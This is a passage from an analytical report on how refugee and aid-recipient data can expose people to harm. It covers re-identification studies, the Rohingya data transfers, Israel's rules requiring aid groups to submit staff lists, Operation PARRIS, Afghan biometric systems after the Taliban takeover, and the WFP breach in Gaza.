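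Their work also exposes a weakness in k-anonymity, which requires the publisher to decide in advance which columns a searcher might know. The publisher cannot do this for film ratings, because one searcher may know how a person rated a comedy and another how they rated a documentary. A long household survey has some of the same difficulty, because a neighbour may know facts that no registry records, such as that a family owns a boat or lost a child.

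Phone records are even more distinctive. In 2013 de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and a time, singled out 95% of people in a dataset of 1.5 million. Critics replied that the rate would fall sharply in larger populations, and El Emam estimated about 1% for some 20 million people. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye tested El Emam's method on their own data in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021). From a sample of 200,000 people, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the true figure was about 70%. Under their own model, four points would single out 93% of 60 million people, although they could prove only that the share was at least 22%.

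That dispute matters little for Halm, which is tiny by comparison. A more important difference is that these records locate a phone only to the nearest antenna, or to about a square kilometre. Forty thousand people in a camp might share a few antennas, so their daily movements would look much alike. Their journeys to the camp would probably distinguish them better. People who seldom use a phone also leave fewer location points. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in Shenzhen, and that including infrequent callers lowered the city's overall re-identification risk.

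Phone records are both useful to relief planners and risky because they show where each phone goes over time. *Context-Aware Displacement Estimation from Mobile Phone Data* (2026) describes a way to measure displacement after a disaster by following each phone for days or weeks under a scrambled identifier. Its published results include only totals for municipalities or larger areas, with small counts withheld. The underlying records are still pseudonymised rather than anonymous, because the network operator keeps the key and the scrambled identifier links each person's movements.

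### Risk assessments of humanitarian surveys

Between the start of 2018 and August 2019, the Centre for Humanitarian Data assessed 59 datasets that organisations had uploaded to HDX. It judged the risk of identity disclosure too high for publication in 38 of them. The contributors of 14 let the HDX team apply statistical disclosure control, which means changing or withholding parts of a dataset to lower the risk. The team reduced the estimated risk to 5% or less, its threshold at the time, in all 14, but only five became public. The other 33 of the 38 either were removed from the platform or stayed private on it.

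Nearly two-thirds of these files failed a test that assumes a searcher already knows the quasi-identifiers, so removing names had not been enough to meet the standard of the platform publishing them. This does not mean that someone could have named two-thirds of the respondents. The Centre for Humanitarian Data did not report trying to name anyone, and the 59 files may not be typical of humanitarian surveys.

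A survey by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), *SEN_2015_RIMA*, provides a real example of this calculation, though its respondents were people in a drought-prone part of Senegal, not refugees. The file records twelve quasi-identifiers for 414 households, including commune, ethnic group, household size and the age of the household's head. Before any changes, 403 households had a unique combination of these values. After FAO analysts grouped ages, household sizes and other values into broader categories, 306 were still unique. To leave no household unique, the analysts also had to blank individual answers, including the number of children for 117 households and the commune for 112. Even then, 338 households were in groups of fewer than five matching households.

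All these counts measure uniqueness within the sample. Some of the 403 households surely matched at least one of the thousands of households that nobody interviewed, but the file cannot show how many.

The Centre's guidance describes a nutrition survey by UNHCR, whose staff calculate the risk of identification with a free program called sdcMicro and agree on an acceptable level with the unit that collected the data. They would normally have grouped ages into brackets to reduce the risk, but nutritionists need a small child's age in months to tell whether the child is malnourished. The team therefore kept the exact ages and removed the date of birth and the date of the survey. Anyone who has a child's age in months and the survey date can work out roughly when the child was born, so leaving in the survey date would have undone much of the benefit of removing the birth date.

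UNHCR was still building its public library of survey files at the time. The Joint Data Center on Forced Displacement's *End of Activity Summary Responsible Data Access* (2024) describes a team that now has a curation handbook and appropriate procedures.

REACH, which runs needs assessments in crises, had less experience with disclosure control. It began looking into the method in June 2018, after the HDX team applied sdcMicro to one of its datasets, and a year later had not yet used it itself. REACH thought that running a script on every dataset would be fairly easy, but it expected the bottleneck to be the staff time needed to decide which variables to remove and how to interpret the results, because those decisions require local knowledge. It also worried that staff would rely on the score and stop thinking about other risks. Halm's 1.5% average shows that this worry is reasonable.

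### What displacement changes

Standard advice on survey data assumes that few people would try to identify respondents. IHSN, for example, expects low motivation to do so with household surveys in developing countries because there is "little to gain in re-identifying respondents". That may be true of the survey in Senegal, but an army hunting a minority has a strong motive to identify people from that group.

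Matching against the home state's civil registry also changes which columns matter. The official can use district of origin, ages and family structure to match Mara's row, but not her block, because Veldia has no record of which block she lives in. He has to distinguish her from everyone in Tesk, not just the residents of Dorra. Once he has found her row, he can see from the block where she lives.

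Large families are easier to pick out. The UK Data Service's *Disclosure Assessment* lists a large household among the details that can identify someone indirectly. If a file gives each child's age, from 0 to 17, a family with three children has one of 1,140 possible combinations of ages, and a family with five has one of 26,334. Some combinations are more common than others, so the effective number is smaller, but it still grows quickly with each child. The World Bank's *Anonymization Report* for a survey that followed UNHCR's handbook says that, to make people harder to identify, the team removed some members at random from households of more than ten people and blanked the country of birth for ten individuals.

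Displacement also makes matching harder. People move between blocks or leave the camp, so a searcher using last spring's survey may go to the wrong shelter. A clerk may guess an age two years off the one in the registry, so an exact match fails. Few refugees will have left the kind of public trail that film reviewers leave online, and some share a phone. The survey may also have missed the person a searcher is looking for, as it would miss 19 out of 20 residents in the Halm example.

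It is unclear how much protection this gives. Narayanan and Shmatikov's method tolerated wrong dates and some wrong ratings because it scored near matches, and someone could score ages and villages the same way. But tolerating more error lets in more false candidates, and a household row offers fewer clues than a long list of films. An official who accepts weak matches may go after a different woman of 37 or 38, and a measure of Mara's risk would not include the danger to that woman.

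Someone who already knows a family may not need a registry to identify it in records without names. FAO's analysts planned for two threats, matching against other datasets and "spontaneous recognition", where a reader realises whom a row describes. They listed possessions such as a tractor, a motorcycle or a boat as likely to identify a household. In a camp, an informer in the next shelter may recognise a mother of three whose own mother can hardly walk, even if the official records are poor.

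## Data handed over by agreement, under pressure or for a new purpose

An official in Veldia would not need to match anonymous survey rows to a civil registry if the government of Sarn sent him the camp register with names included. This can happen without anyone breaking into a system. The holder may have agreed to share the records, a government may demand them as a condition of letting an aid group work, or an authority may find a new use for files it already has.

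### The Rohingya register

Myanmar denies citizenship to the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from its Rakhine State, and has driven more than 800,000 of them into Bangladesh since 2016. In November 2017 the two governments agreed on a procedure for sending refugees back, under which Bangladesh would first submit lists for Myanmar to check. Bangladesh had already registered the refugees, but according to an independent evaluation of UNHCR's work, these records lacked the detail on home villages and families that the lists would require.

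In June 2018, Bangladesh and UNHCR began jointly registering Rohingya refugees. Staff recorded each family's members, place of origin and relatives overseas, and took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. UNHCR shared much of this data with Bangladesh, which gave everyone over 12 an identity card called the Smart Card. Refugees needed the card for food, health care and other services. Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh also sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data on each person, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). UNHCR said it had no part in drawing up these lists, but confirmed that from 2019 their contents came from analogue versions of the data it had gathered, such as non-digital images of thumbprints.

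The main dispute is whether the refugees agreed to this. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 of them between September 2020 and March 2021. UNHCR replied to Human Rights Watch's questions and later issued a public rebuttal, which Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group* reproduces in part.

| Point in dispute | Refugees interviewed | UNHCR |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff ask about sharing data with Myanmar? | 23 of 24 said no | Yes, separately and expressly |
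| Could someone refuse and still get the card? | The one man who remembered the question thought not | Yes, with the same services |
| How did staff record the answer? | A field officer typed, then printed a receipt in English | Each refugee signed a form with a tick box |

Human Rights Watch saw one of the receipts. It has a "yes" or "no" box for sharing the data with Myanmar's government, which supports UNHCR's claim that the question existed but doesn't show whether anyone read the question aloud. One man noticed on his way home that an officer had ticked "yes" for him without asking. Only three of the 24 could read English, so most of the others could not have caught such a mistake.

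Interviews with 24 refugees cannot show how often this happened among more than 800,000, and the sample was unusual. Twenty-one of them were on lists of people Myanmar had cleared for return, which covered about 42,000 people, or 5% of the names submitted. If UNHCR's account is right, anyone who refused should not have been on a list based on its data, so the interviews would tend to miss those people. But many of the refugees interviewed should then have remembered being asked and saying yes, and only one did. The interviews took place two years or more after registration began, so some refugees may have forgotten a brief question.

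UNHCR could narrow the dispute by publishing how many people refused. It told Human Rights Watch that the vast majority had consented but gave no number. Radio Free Asia cites a figure of 852,701 refugees registered in the joint exercise. If the 830,000 names came from the same population, Bangladesh left out fewer than 3% of the registered refugees for any reason. That is equally consistent with near-universal consent and with officers ticking "yes" by habit. This comparison is rough because the earliest lists predate the use of UNHCR's data.

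UNHCR's public statements cannot have helped refugees understand the exercise. Refugees protested in late 2018, partly because they feared the data would help force them back. In September, an assistant registration officer told listeners of a Rohingya radio programme that the Smart Card had no association with repatriation. He also said that Bangladesh would share limited information with Myanmar about people's identities and home villages, but did not mention photographs or thumbprints. In November, a UNHCR official told Reuters that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR says that Reuters quoted this selectively, and that staff consistently distinguished between checking who was eligible to return and returning anyone. It also concedes that a fuller explanation might have helped refugees understand in some cases.

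UNHCR had a serious reason to take part, because a record tying a Rohingya family to a village in Myanmar could one day help the family return. Most Rohingya have no papers proving they come from Myanmar, and many said they wanted to go home if it became safe. Yet UNHCR's own guidelines say it should not share information on individual cases with the authorities of the country of origin. The data went to Myanmar through Bangladesh, but UNHCR knew where they were going. Its policy also requires a data protection impact assessment before such a transfer. UNHCR carried out several smaller risk assessments instead, and Human Rights Watch found no sign that these considered Bangladesh's forced returns of Rohingya in the 1970s and 1990s.

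The established harm is fear and displacement within the camps. All 21 interviewees on the cleared lists left their shelters and hid in other camps. One said that Bangladeshi security forces had threatened to bulldoze his family's hut if the family didn't go back. By 2021 Bangladesh had not forced any of the listed refugees to return, and UNHCR said that its staff had looked for harm caused by the data sharing and found none. Human Rights Watch did not document any resulting arrest or killing. One man said that his name was also on a Myanmar government list of suspected members of an armed group, and he feared that his clearance was a trap. In February 2021 Myanmar's military seized control of the government, which already had the lists.

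### Israel's demand for staff lists

UNHCR entered into the arrangement in Bangladesh willingly, but many international aid groups in Gaza and the West Bank wanted to refuse Israel's demand for staff details. A government resolution of December 2024 requires international aid groups working there to register with Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs and Combating Antisemitism. The National (2026) reports that they must name all Palestinian and foreign staff involved in managing and carrying out their work, with passport and identification numbers. The ministry leads a committee that decides on each application. According to *High Court upholds rules requiring Gaza, West Bank aid groups* (Hasson, 2026), the committee includes the Defence Ministry and other security bodies, so the names would not stay with a civilian registrar.

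On 30 December 2025, Israel told 37 organisations that their registrations would expire the next day and that they had 60 days to wind down. The 37 included Oxfam, the Norwegian Refugee Council and Doctors Without Borders (MSF). COGAT, the Israeli defence body that oversees aid to Gaza, said the process was meant to stop Hamas from exploiting aid. In a statement in Fortune (2025), it said Hamas had previously operated under the cover of certain international aid organisations, "knowingly or unknowingly".

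COGAT also said that the groups on its list brought in less than 1% of the aid entering Gaza. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Humanitarian organisations petition Israeli High Court as closure deadline approaches* (2026) credits international NGOs, working with the UN and Palestinian partners, with supporting or delivering more than half of food assistance and 60% of field hospitals' operations. Both claims could be true. COGAT counted what the barred groups bring across the border. The Norwegian Refugee Council's figures include NGOs that Israel had approved, and they cover services inside Gaza, some of which, such as surgery, add almost nothing to the tonnage of incoming aid.

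Aid groups fear that Israel would use the names to retaliate against their staff. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Israeli attacks had killed 543 aid workers in Gaza by September 2025. It also found that Israeli forces had attacked eight aid-worker locations after the organisations had given Israel the exact coordinates. Sharing data with the army had not kept people safe, although the attacks do not show that the forces used the coordinates to choose their targets. No one appears to have documented an attack or arrest that resulted from a staff list submitted for registration. Israel had approved 30 applications by March 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Those organisations presumably supplied names, because the rules require it, but it is unclear what the committee has done with them.

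Under the rules, the committee could also use the names for purposes other than looking for members of Hamas. Hasson writes that it can refuse or deregister an organisation if staff members have published calls to boycott Israel in the past seven years. Someone with a list of names could search for such calls, and the whole organisation might lose its permit because of what one nurse had posted.

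In January 2026 MSF offered a compromise: it would share a defined list of staff, but only with the express agreement of each person on it. It asked Israel to guarantee that it would use the names only for the stated administrative purpose and would not put staff at risk. MSF also wanted to keep control of its hiring and medical supplies, and asked Israel to stop defaming it. *MSF will not share staff information about its colleagues in Palestine* (Doctors Without Borders, 2026) explains that MSF did not get these assurances and withheld the list. Even with a written promise, MSF would have found it hard to check how Israel used the names after receiving them.

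On 22 February 2026, seventeen aid organisations and their umbrella body, AIDA, petitioned Israel's High Court. Five days later, the court issued a temporary injunction that froze the order to cease operations. The UN and its partners understood the injunction to bar any change to the groups' registration status until further notice (OCHA, *Statement by the Humanitarian Country Team of the Occupied Palestinian Territory*). After a hearing in March, AIDA (2026) said the groups would continue the case.

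The petitioners relied heavily on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which restricts sending personal data outside the EU. The European Commission has accepted Israel's data protection as adequate, but the petitioners said this decision does not extend to the occupied territories. They also cited *Schrems II*, a judgment of the EU's highest court, which they read as prohibiting transfers to places where no independent court oversees the security agencies. They argued that handing over the lists could expose them to heavy fines and claims from their own employees.

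They proposed alternatives, including independent screening against sanctions lists and vetting systems that donors would audit. The Norwegian Refugee Council says Israel gave no substantive response. Independent screening would protect staff much better, but it could find only people already on the lists used. Israel could reasonably object that its intelligence services suspect people who are not on those lists.

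The court rejected the petition on 19 May 2026 and gave the organisations 30 days to submit the lists or stop operating. It called the demand "a limited and proportionate measure" that followed from the state's duty to protect its security, The Jerusalem Post reports. Hasson writes that the judges found the GDPR itself allows employers to transfer staff information for security reasons in some circumstances. But an Israeli court's reading of European law would not bind a European regulator, so a group that complied could still face a penalty at home.

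It is still unclear whether any of the petitioners handed over a list by the deadline, around 18 June. In the *Joint statement on humanitarian access in Gaza and the registration law* (2026), published by the Spanish Foreign Ministry, 21 governments and an EU commissioner had urged Israel on 9 June not to implement the law in its current form. Some projects had continued without registration. In Al Arabiya's *Israel says top court upholds aid groups Gaza ban* (2026), MSF's head of mission said just after the ruling that its local staff were still working in Gaza, using saved supplies that he did not know how to replace. Hasson describes other deregistered groups that had lost their foreign employees and had to buy goods inside Gaza, where shortages had pushed up food prices.

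Later events suggest long-term restriction more than a single mass closure. On 20 July the High Court heard petitions from Save the Children, Diakonia and CESVI, which Israel had refused to register on other grounds, including public statements and alleged ties to banned groups. *High Court urges international aid groups to withdraw registration petitions* (Jerusalem Post) reports that the judges saw no grounds to intervene and doubted that the lack of registration prevented the organisations from helping people. In September, Riad Othman of the German aid group medico international said in *NGOs in Palästina* that Israel no longer issued longer-term visas to international NGO staff, whether or not their organisation was registered. If he is right, a group that gave up its staff list would still not get its foreign employees back. In late November, al-Rozzi (2026) was still asking in *Israel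 Continues to Dismantle the Humanitarian System That Keeps Gaza Alive* whether the aid system could keep functioning under Israeli restrictions.

### Operation PARRIS

The United States government already held records on the refugees it had admitted, because it had screened them itself. In November 2025, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) ordered a review of the cases of more than 200,000 refugees who had entered between January 2021 and February 2025. It also stopped processing their applications for permanent residence (green cards). On 9 January 2026, it announced Operation PARRIS, short for Post-Admission Refugee Reverification and Integrity Strengthening. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026) records that the operation would start with 5,600 refugees in Minnesota who did not yet have green cards.

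The announcement promised background checks and new interviews. Within days, immigration agents were arresting refugees at home. The plaintiffs in a class action, *U.H.A. v. Bondi*, said agents had woken at least a hundred families by banging on their doors, tricked people into coming outside, or followed them in their cars. Estimates of the arrests range from about 100, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New DHS memo outlines plan to detain refugees for further vetting*, to 150 or more, in the National Immigration Forum's *Operation PARRIS and Refugee Arrests and Re-Vetting*. Agents flew dozens of the refugees to Texas, where officers asked them the same questions they had answered before their admission. The government then released some of them outside the detention centres without their documents or a way home.

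The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes USCIS, described the operation as a measure against fraud. According to JURIST's *US judge temporarily blocks arrests of refugees in Minnesota* (2026), DHS called Minnesota "ground zero for the war on fraud". DHS said it had begun referring cases of fraud and other crimes for enforcement, but by late March there was no public sign that any of the arrested refugees had lost their status. The harm in this case is better documented than in the other two, but it consists of arrest and detention, not deportation.

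On 28 January Judge John Tunheim halted the arrests in Minnesota and ordered the government to release the detained refugees and bring back those it had moved. DHS then broadened its claim in a memo of 18 February, in which two senior officials wrote that the law required the department to find and arrest any refugee who still had no green card a year after arrival. They relied on a provision that such refugees must "return or be returned" to the department's custody for inspection. A USCIS spokesperson called this a clear legal requirement. Judge Tunheim read "custody" as a brief check and on 27 February issued a longer-lasting injunction for Minnesota. On 23 March a federal court in Massachusetts paused such arrests nationwide until it decides another case, *Jean A. v. Noem*. The government did not oppose the pause.

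As of late March 2026, the door-to-door arrests had stopped, but the re-examination continued. Refugees in Minnesota and elsewhere were receiving letters calling them to interviews, sometimes with only a day's notice. The National Immigration Forum reports that officers were again asking about the refugees' original claims for refugee status, apparently to find reasons to revoke that status.

It is clearer how the agents chose people than how they found them. All those arrested had entered in the same four-year period and had no green card. USCIS has both facts in its own files, so a simple query would have produced the list. The published accounts do not establish where the agents got home addresses. Green-card applications are one plausible source, since some of those arrested had applied. The later letters also show that the government had postal addresses for at least some refugees. It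 is unclear whether agents used ELITE, a tool that maps people whom immigration officers may want to arrest. There is no evidence that UNHCR or a resettlement charity supplied addresses for the operation.

Officials could fairly say that the interviews served the original purpose, because the refugees had given their histories for vetting and the government was vetting them again. The arrests, however, were a new purpose, because guidance in force from 2010 until December 2025 said that the lack of a green card was not in itself a reason to detain a refugee. The same entry in the file now had different consequences, and refugees could not correct it because USCIS had frozen their applications.

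### Consent when aid depends on registration

UNHCR's 2020 guide on deciding refugee claims requires that people who consent to sharing their information know who will receive it and how the recipient is likely to use it. They must be able to refuse or withdraw consent without adverse consequences, and UNHCR must ask again before it discloses the information to a new recipient or for a purpose they would not have expected.

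Suppose the clerk in Dorra asks Mara Oren, who has to register to get food, whether Sarn may send her family's record to Veldia. The rules may entitle her to food whatever she answers, but that doesn't help her if nobody tells her or she doesn't believe it. The Rohingya man who remembered the question said, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card". UNHCR may well have given the same services to everyone who refused, but that would not show that the others had agreed freely.

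Mara would also be deciding for her mother and her children. The register in Bangladesh also covered relatives overseas, who were not there to be asked. MSF's plan to seek each employee's agreement avoids that problem, but employees would still be under pressure. A nurse in Gaza who knows that her clinic may close without a list is hardly free to keep her name off it.

Circumstances can also change after someone agrees. The same Rohingya man had assumed that UNHCR would allow sharing only once returns were safe, and then the military took power in Myanmar. In Malaysia in 2021, UNHCR was sharing refugees' data with the government so that they could be vaccinated against COVID-19. A minister had promised in February that no one would be arrested for coming forward, but in late May the government announced that it would arrest people without valid papers to vaccinate them. A refugee who had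 relied on the promise could withdraw consent to further sharing, but the government would still have the data it had already received.

An agency can give refugees a freer choice about sharing their data by asking at a different time. Human Rights Watch recommends separating registration for aid from the return process, ideally with a barrier between the databases, and sending refugees' details to their home government only after they have decided to go back. At that point a refugee has a reason to want that government to recognise her, and her answer no longer seems to determine whether her children get food. This would make returns slower, and governments eager to see refugees leave may not accept it. Until the two processes are separated, the agency has to decide for itself whether a transfer is safe, and refuse if it is not, even when the refugee has ticked "yes".

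Better consent procedures would have done little to protect the refugees in Minnesota. They had to go through the original screening to be admitted, and the government did not need their permission to reopen their files. A court order stopped the arrests by limiting what the government could do to the refugees.

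## Data taken by seizure or intrusion

A judge could halt the arrests in Minnesota because he had authority over the agency that held the files. No judge has that authority over an army that captures a ministry's computers, or over an unknown intruder who copies an aid agency's database. The people who built the database can seldom find out how the new holder uses it.

The evidence in such cases falls into three grades. Exposure means that someone hostile or unknown obtained the data, or had the chance to. Attempted use means that someone tried to find or check a person with the data. Demonstrated harm requires a victim and evidence that the data led the persecutor to them. The Minnesota arrests count as demonstrated harm because agents selected people using facts in the government's own files. Most reports of captured or stolen data establish only exposure.

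### What the Taliban captured in 2021

Bajak (2021) reports in *U.S.-built databases, biometric data a potential tool of the Taliban* that the databases the United States and its allies built for Afghanistan cost hundreds of millions of dollars over two decades. Most were built for running a state and fighting a war, not for humanitarian work. Still, as with aid registers, foreign donors paid for them, and officials collected fingerprints partly to prevent fraud. UN agencies also held biometrics on Afghans for food distribution and refugee tracking, but Bajak does not report that the Taliban obtained those.

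Kabul fell on 15 August 2021. What the Taliban gained differed from one system to the next.

| System | Whose records | Reported fate |
|---|---|---|
| Handheld scanners (HIIDE) | At least several thousand profiles could fit on each device | Taliban captured some |
| Afghan biometric database (AABIS) | 8.5 million records: recruits, suspects, civilians | Erased, according to a Pentagon engineer |
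| Army and police payroll (APPS) | More than 700,000 people | Disputed |
| National statistics agency | Irises and fingerprints of about 9 million people | Stayed |
| Civil service biometrics | 420,000 government employees | Stayed |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges and their families | Stayed, the judges believe |

The US military used handheld scanners in Afghanistan to record irises, fingerprints and faces and check them against larger databases. A special operations official and three former military personnel told The Intercept that the Taliban had seized some of the devices during their offensive. Two US officers said in Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (March 2022) that the military was using two generations of the device. The older one kept much of its data on an internal drive. The newer one relied more on a network connection but still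 stored profiles of local people who worked on US projects, including which US agency they worked for. A captured scanner would not contain the Pentagon's whole central database, which held records on at least 2.5 million people in the country, and neither account establishes that it could still connect to that database. One former special operations soldier doubted that the Taliban had the equipment to use the data, though he thought Pakistan's intelligence service did.

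The Afghan government's biometric database, AABIS, began as a way to keep Taliban members and criminals out of the army and police, and later grew to include civilians. William Graves, chief engineer at the Pentagon's biometrics office, told Bajak that the entire database had been wiped with military-grade software before the US withdrawal. A former Afghan security official said the same of 20 years of intercepted phone and internet traffic. Six months later, Human Rights Watch reported that it was still unknown whether the Taliban had access to AABIS. Erasing the central database would not have removed profiles already stored on a scanner.

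Accounts conflict on whether the Taliban obtained the Afghan army and police payroll data. The system had more than 40 fields per person, including the names of fathers and grandfathers, and some records went back 40 years. It also listed the addresses, jobs and family ties of the two people who had to vouch for each recruit, so it could expose people who had never served. A UN Development Programme employee told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had "unfettered access to every government system". A former government adviser said that ministry staff had lost access to the payroll a week before Kabul fell, and that they believed the United States had removed the servers. Neither account is first-hand. The UN employee inferred access from the fact that the Taliban were now the government, and the adviser was repeating what technicians had told him. The US government could probably settle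 the question, but it gave Human Rights Watch no substantive answer.

Two contractors told Bajak that the payroll system fetched fingerprints and iris scans from a separate biometric database. If the Pentagon did erase that database, someone who captured the payroll might have found names and family details but no fingerprints to match. The Taliban also seem to have needed technical help. One contractor said that he and his co-workers received phone calls summoning them to the Defence Ministry. Human Rights Watch heard that the Taliban had detained two senior employees of a company that maintained one of the systems, to force it to continue the work, and that the company refused. The Taliban would have had less reason to do this if they could already run the systems themselves, although even a working database needs maintenance.

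There is less doubt about the civilian systems. Afghans had needed a biometric scan to get a passport or driving licence or to sit a university entrance exam. The national identity system also recorded religion, ethnicity, tribal links and profession. Disputes over whether to include ethnicity and religion had delayed the system for most of a decade, because people feared the entries would mark out minorities.

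Some Afghans had protected themselves by hiding their occupations when they registered for identity cards. A deputy commander in the armed forces registered as a farmer, and five of the six judges whom Human Rights Watch interviewed did not give their profession. But the Supreme Court's payroll system held judges' fingerprints alongside their home addresses and car number plates. Anyone who had both systems and software to compare the fingerprints could link a judge's identity card record to the payroll record, even if every other detail differed.

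### Evidence that the Taliban used the data

In early November 2021, Taliban forces stormed the house of a former military commander at night and held him for 12 days. They took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with a HIIDE device, which he recognised from his US training. He told Human Rights Watch that his captors said they were checking whether he had been in the military and would kill him if they could confirm it. The device found no match, and they let him go.

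This is clear evidence of attempted use, but not of which data the device searched. The scanner may have held only a few thousand people's records from another district, or it may have tried to reach a central database that no longer existed or that the Taliban could not open. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* suggests that the failed match could mean someone had prevented misuse of the data. That would fit Graves's account of the erasure, since an army commander should have been in AABIS, but one failed scan is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The Taliban also had simpler methods. The same man had seen them at checkpoints comparing people's names and faces with lists of former soldiers and police, and nobody has established where the lists came from.

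The judges' accounts suggest the Taliban may have succeeded in other cases. All six thought the Taliban were using the court's payroll system to look for judges. One judge, known for her work against domestic violence, fled her home before Taliban members stormed it. They then went to her mother's house. Her parents lived apart, and she believed that only the court's system contained her mother's address. She may be right, but a neighbour or colleague could also have known it.

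In another case, Taliban officials arrested a judge at the passport office in Bamiyan, where he was trying to renew his passport to leave the country. According to members of a Telegram group for judges, his fingerprints had helped officials identify him. If that is true, it is demonstrated harm. But the account reached Human Rights Watch through a screenshot and other judges' reports of what the group had said, without details of which database produced the match. A passport clerk might have recognised him instead.

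In August 2021, a Taliban brigade commander reportedly told Zenger News, an American online outlet, that his unit was using US-made scanners to draw on Interior Ministry and other national systems, including for data on journalists and human rights workers. He had reason to exaggerate, because opponents are easier to intimidate if they believe the Taliban can identify anyone.

In 2016 and 2017, years before the Taliban took power, journalists reported that Taliban fighters had stopped buses, used biometric scanners to pick out passengers they took to be members of the security forces, and killed them on the spot. This is the most serious allegation of biometric targeting in Afghanistan, but Human Rights Watch mentions it only briefly and does not identify which data the fighters used. Human Rights Watch also documented the killing or enforced disappearance of 47 former members of the security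 forces between the takeover and the end of October 2021, but it did not trace any of these cases to a particular database.

Overall, the Afghan evidence shows that several systems were exposed and that there were attempts to use the scanners. Harm is plausible, and the Bamiyan arrest may be an example, but no published case has first-hand evidence connecting a named database to a victim.

### The Red Cross and WFP breaches

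An intruder can take a register without capturing any territory, and the people listed in it may not know who has their data. In 2022 a cyber-attack on the International Committee of the Red Cross exposed sensitive information on 515,000 people. Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (2026), a joint statement by civil society groups and academics, describes the records as those of missing people and their families. A persecutor could use such records, which help relatives find each other, to find the same people. In 2023 the Norwegian Refugee Council said that a cyber-attack had hit a database on thousands of people in its projects in one country. The published accounts support grading both incidents as exposure.

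The breach at WFP on 14 May 2026 was larger. The intruders got into People Portal, the app through which people in Gaza register for food and cash. WFP had introduced the app to replace slow in-person registration. According to WFP, the exposed information included names, identity numbers, mobile numbers and location data from about 600,000 households. Antoniuk reports in *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* that the location data included neighbourhoods.

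The app collected much more than that. Access Now lists dates of birth, marital status, relatives' names and identity numbers, pregnancies, disabilities, and how often and how recently a family had been displaced. WFP has not said that the intruders obtained all of this, or how many people are in the 600,000 households. More than 2 million people had registered, or about 3.3 per household if the breach covered everyone. Many families in Gaza are larger than that, so the intruders may have reached nearly the whole register, unless the household count includes duplicate entries or families that registered in parts.

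An anonymous whistleblower told Goldberg and Loy that two days before the breach, an "independent expert" used WFP's feedback channel for aid recipients to report vulnerabilities in the app. WFP's Palestine team passed the warning to headquarters in Rome, where the cybersecurity team replied that it had fixed the problem. The intruders got in that same day, and WFP noticed a day or two later.

WFP confirmed the date of the breach but said it could not answer other questions about the timeline, so this account comes from one person, who did not know the expert's identity. It is also unclear whether the intruders used the flaw that the expert had reported. If they did, the cybersecurity team's fix failed or came too late. Even if they used another flaw, the warning was a reason to take the app offline and examine it. WFP had also been warned earlier, when a 2022 audit of its Palestine operations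 found that it had neither assessed nor mitigated the risks of collecting personal data there, because it lacked the technical capacity.

WFP told the people affected on Telegram on 31 May, 17 days after the breach. 7amleh's *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026), a statement by a Palestinian digital rights group, compares this with a widely used benchmark of 72 hours. Under European law, an organisation must notify the regulator within that time and tell the people at risk "without undue delay". A 17-day wait is hard to defend by either standard, even if WFP took two days to discover the intrusion. The whistleblower said that by 31 May WFP had done no risk assessment for people in Gaza.

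It isn't obvious what people could have done with an earlier warning. WFP advised them to beware of suspicious links and of anyone claiming to represent the agency who asked for information or money. This is sensible advice against fraud, but it doesn't help someone who fears that an armed group now knows their neighbourhood. Aaron Martin, a researcher who advises aid organisations, told Goldberg and Loy that it was unclear what people were supposed to do with the news "besides freak out". Some might have changed their phone numbers, or moved if they had somewhere to go.

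WFP shut down the platform, said it had contained the intrusion, and kept the app offline while it improved security. It continued to provide food and cash through other systems, and said the attack had not affected SCOPE, its main register. Access Now and the other signatories asked WFP to keep the app closed until it had completed a Gaza-specific risk assessment, and to publish an independent investigation. In June 2026, WFP's acting head told the agency's board that the attack was "being managed as well as it can be" (Skau, 2026, *Opening remarks by the Acting Executive Director*). He had just returned from Jerusalem, where he had gone partly because of the attack.

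At that time the investigation was still open. Nobody had claimed responsibility, and WFP had not publicly identified the attacker or explained how they got in. The risk depends heavily on who the attacker was. A criminal gang might want the phone numbers for fraud. A military that already had a population registry would learn few new names, but it could gain current phone numbers and neighbourhoods. Access Now argues that the exposed data are the kind that Israel's military uses in choosing targets, but it presents no evidence that Israel obtained them, so only the exposure is established.

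### How long a stolen register stays useful

Some of the data from Gaza, such as neighbourhoods and phone numbers, will go out of date quickly as families are displaced again and people change numbers. Names, identity numbers and family ties will stay accurate much longer.

If an intruder copied the register at Dorra, where Mara Oren's family lives, the copy would include all ten of her seven-year-old son's fingerprints. Thirty years later he might have another name and nationality, but his fingerprints would have the same pattern. UNHCR can replace a stolen password or ration card, but not a fingerprint. The prints would not show where he was, so whoever held them would have to wait until he touched a scanner at a border, a checkpoint or a passport office. He could avoid such places for a while, but he would be unlikely to do so all his life. The Afghan judges in hiding similarly told Human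 Rights Watch that they thought their biometric records would make it impossible to conceal their identities indefinitely.

Officials can use the family list without a fingerprint scanner. Mara's youngest child was three, too young to be fingerprinted, but the register lists the child's mother, grandmother and siblings. If an official later looks for that child as an adult and cannot find them, the official can visit the relatives, as the Taliban visited the judge's mother. A sister's registration can also make it easier to find someone who never registered.

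The danger also depends on who later holds a copy of the data. Afghans who gave their fingerprints to get a government job in 2015 gave them to their employer. John Woodward, a former CIA officer who pioneered the Pentagon's biometric collection, told Bajak that Pakistani intelligence would be interested in knowing who had worked for the Americans, and that China, Russia and Iran had their own aims. A group that cannot read a captured device can pass it to a state with the means to do so. The original holder cannot recall copies of the data.

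### Why silence is weak evidence of safety

WFP said after the breach that it was unaware of any "misuse or exploitation" of the data. That may well be true, but it is less reassuring if WFP would be unlikely to hear of misuse.

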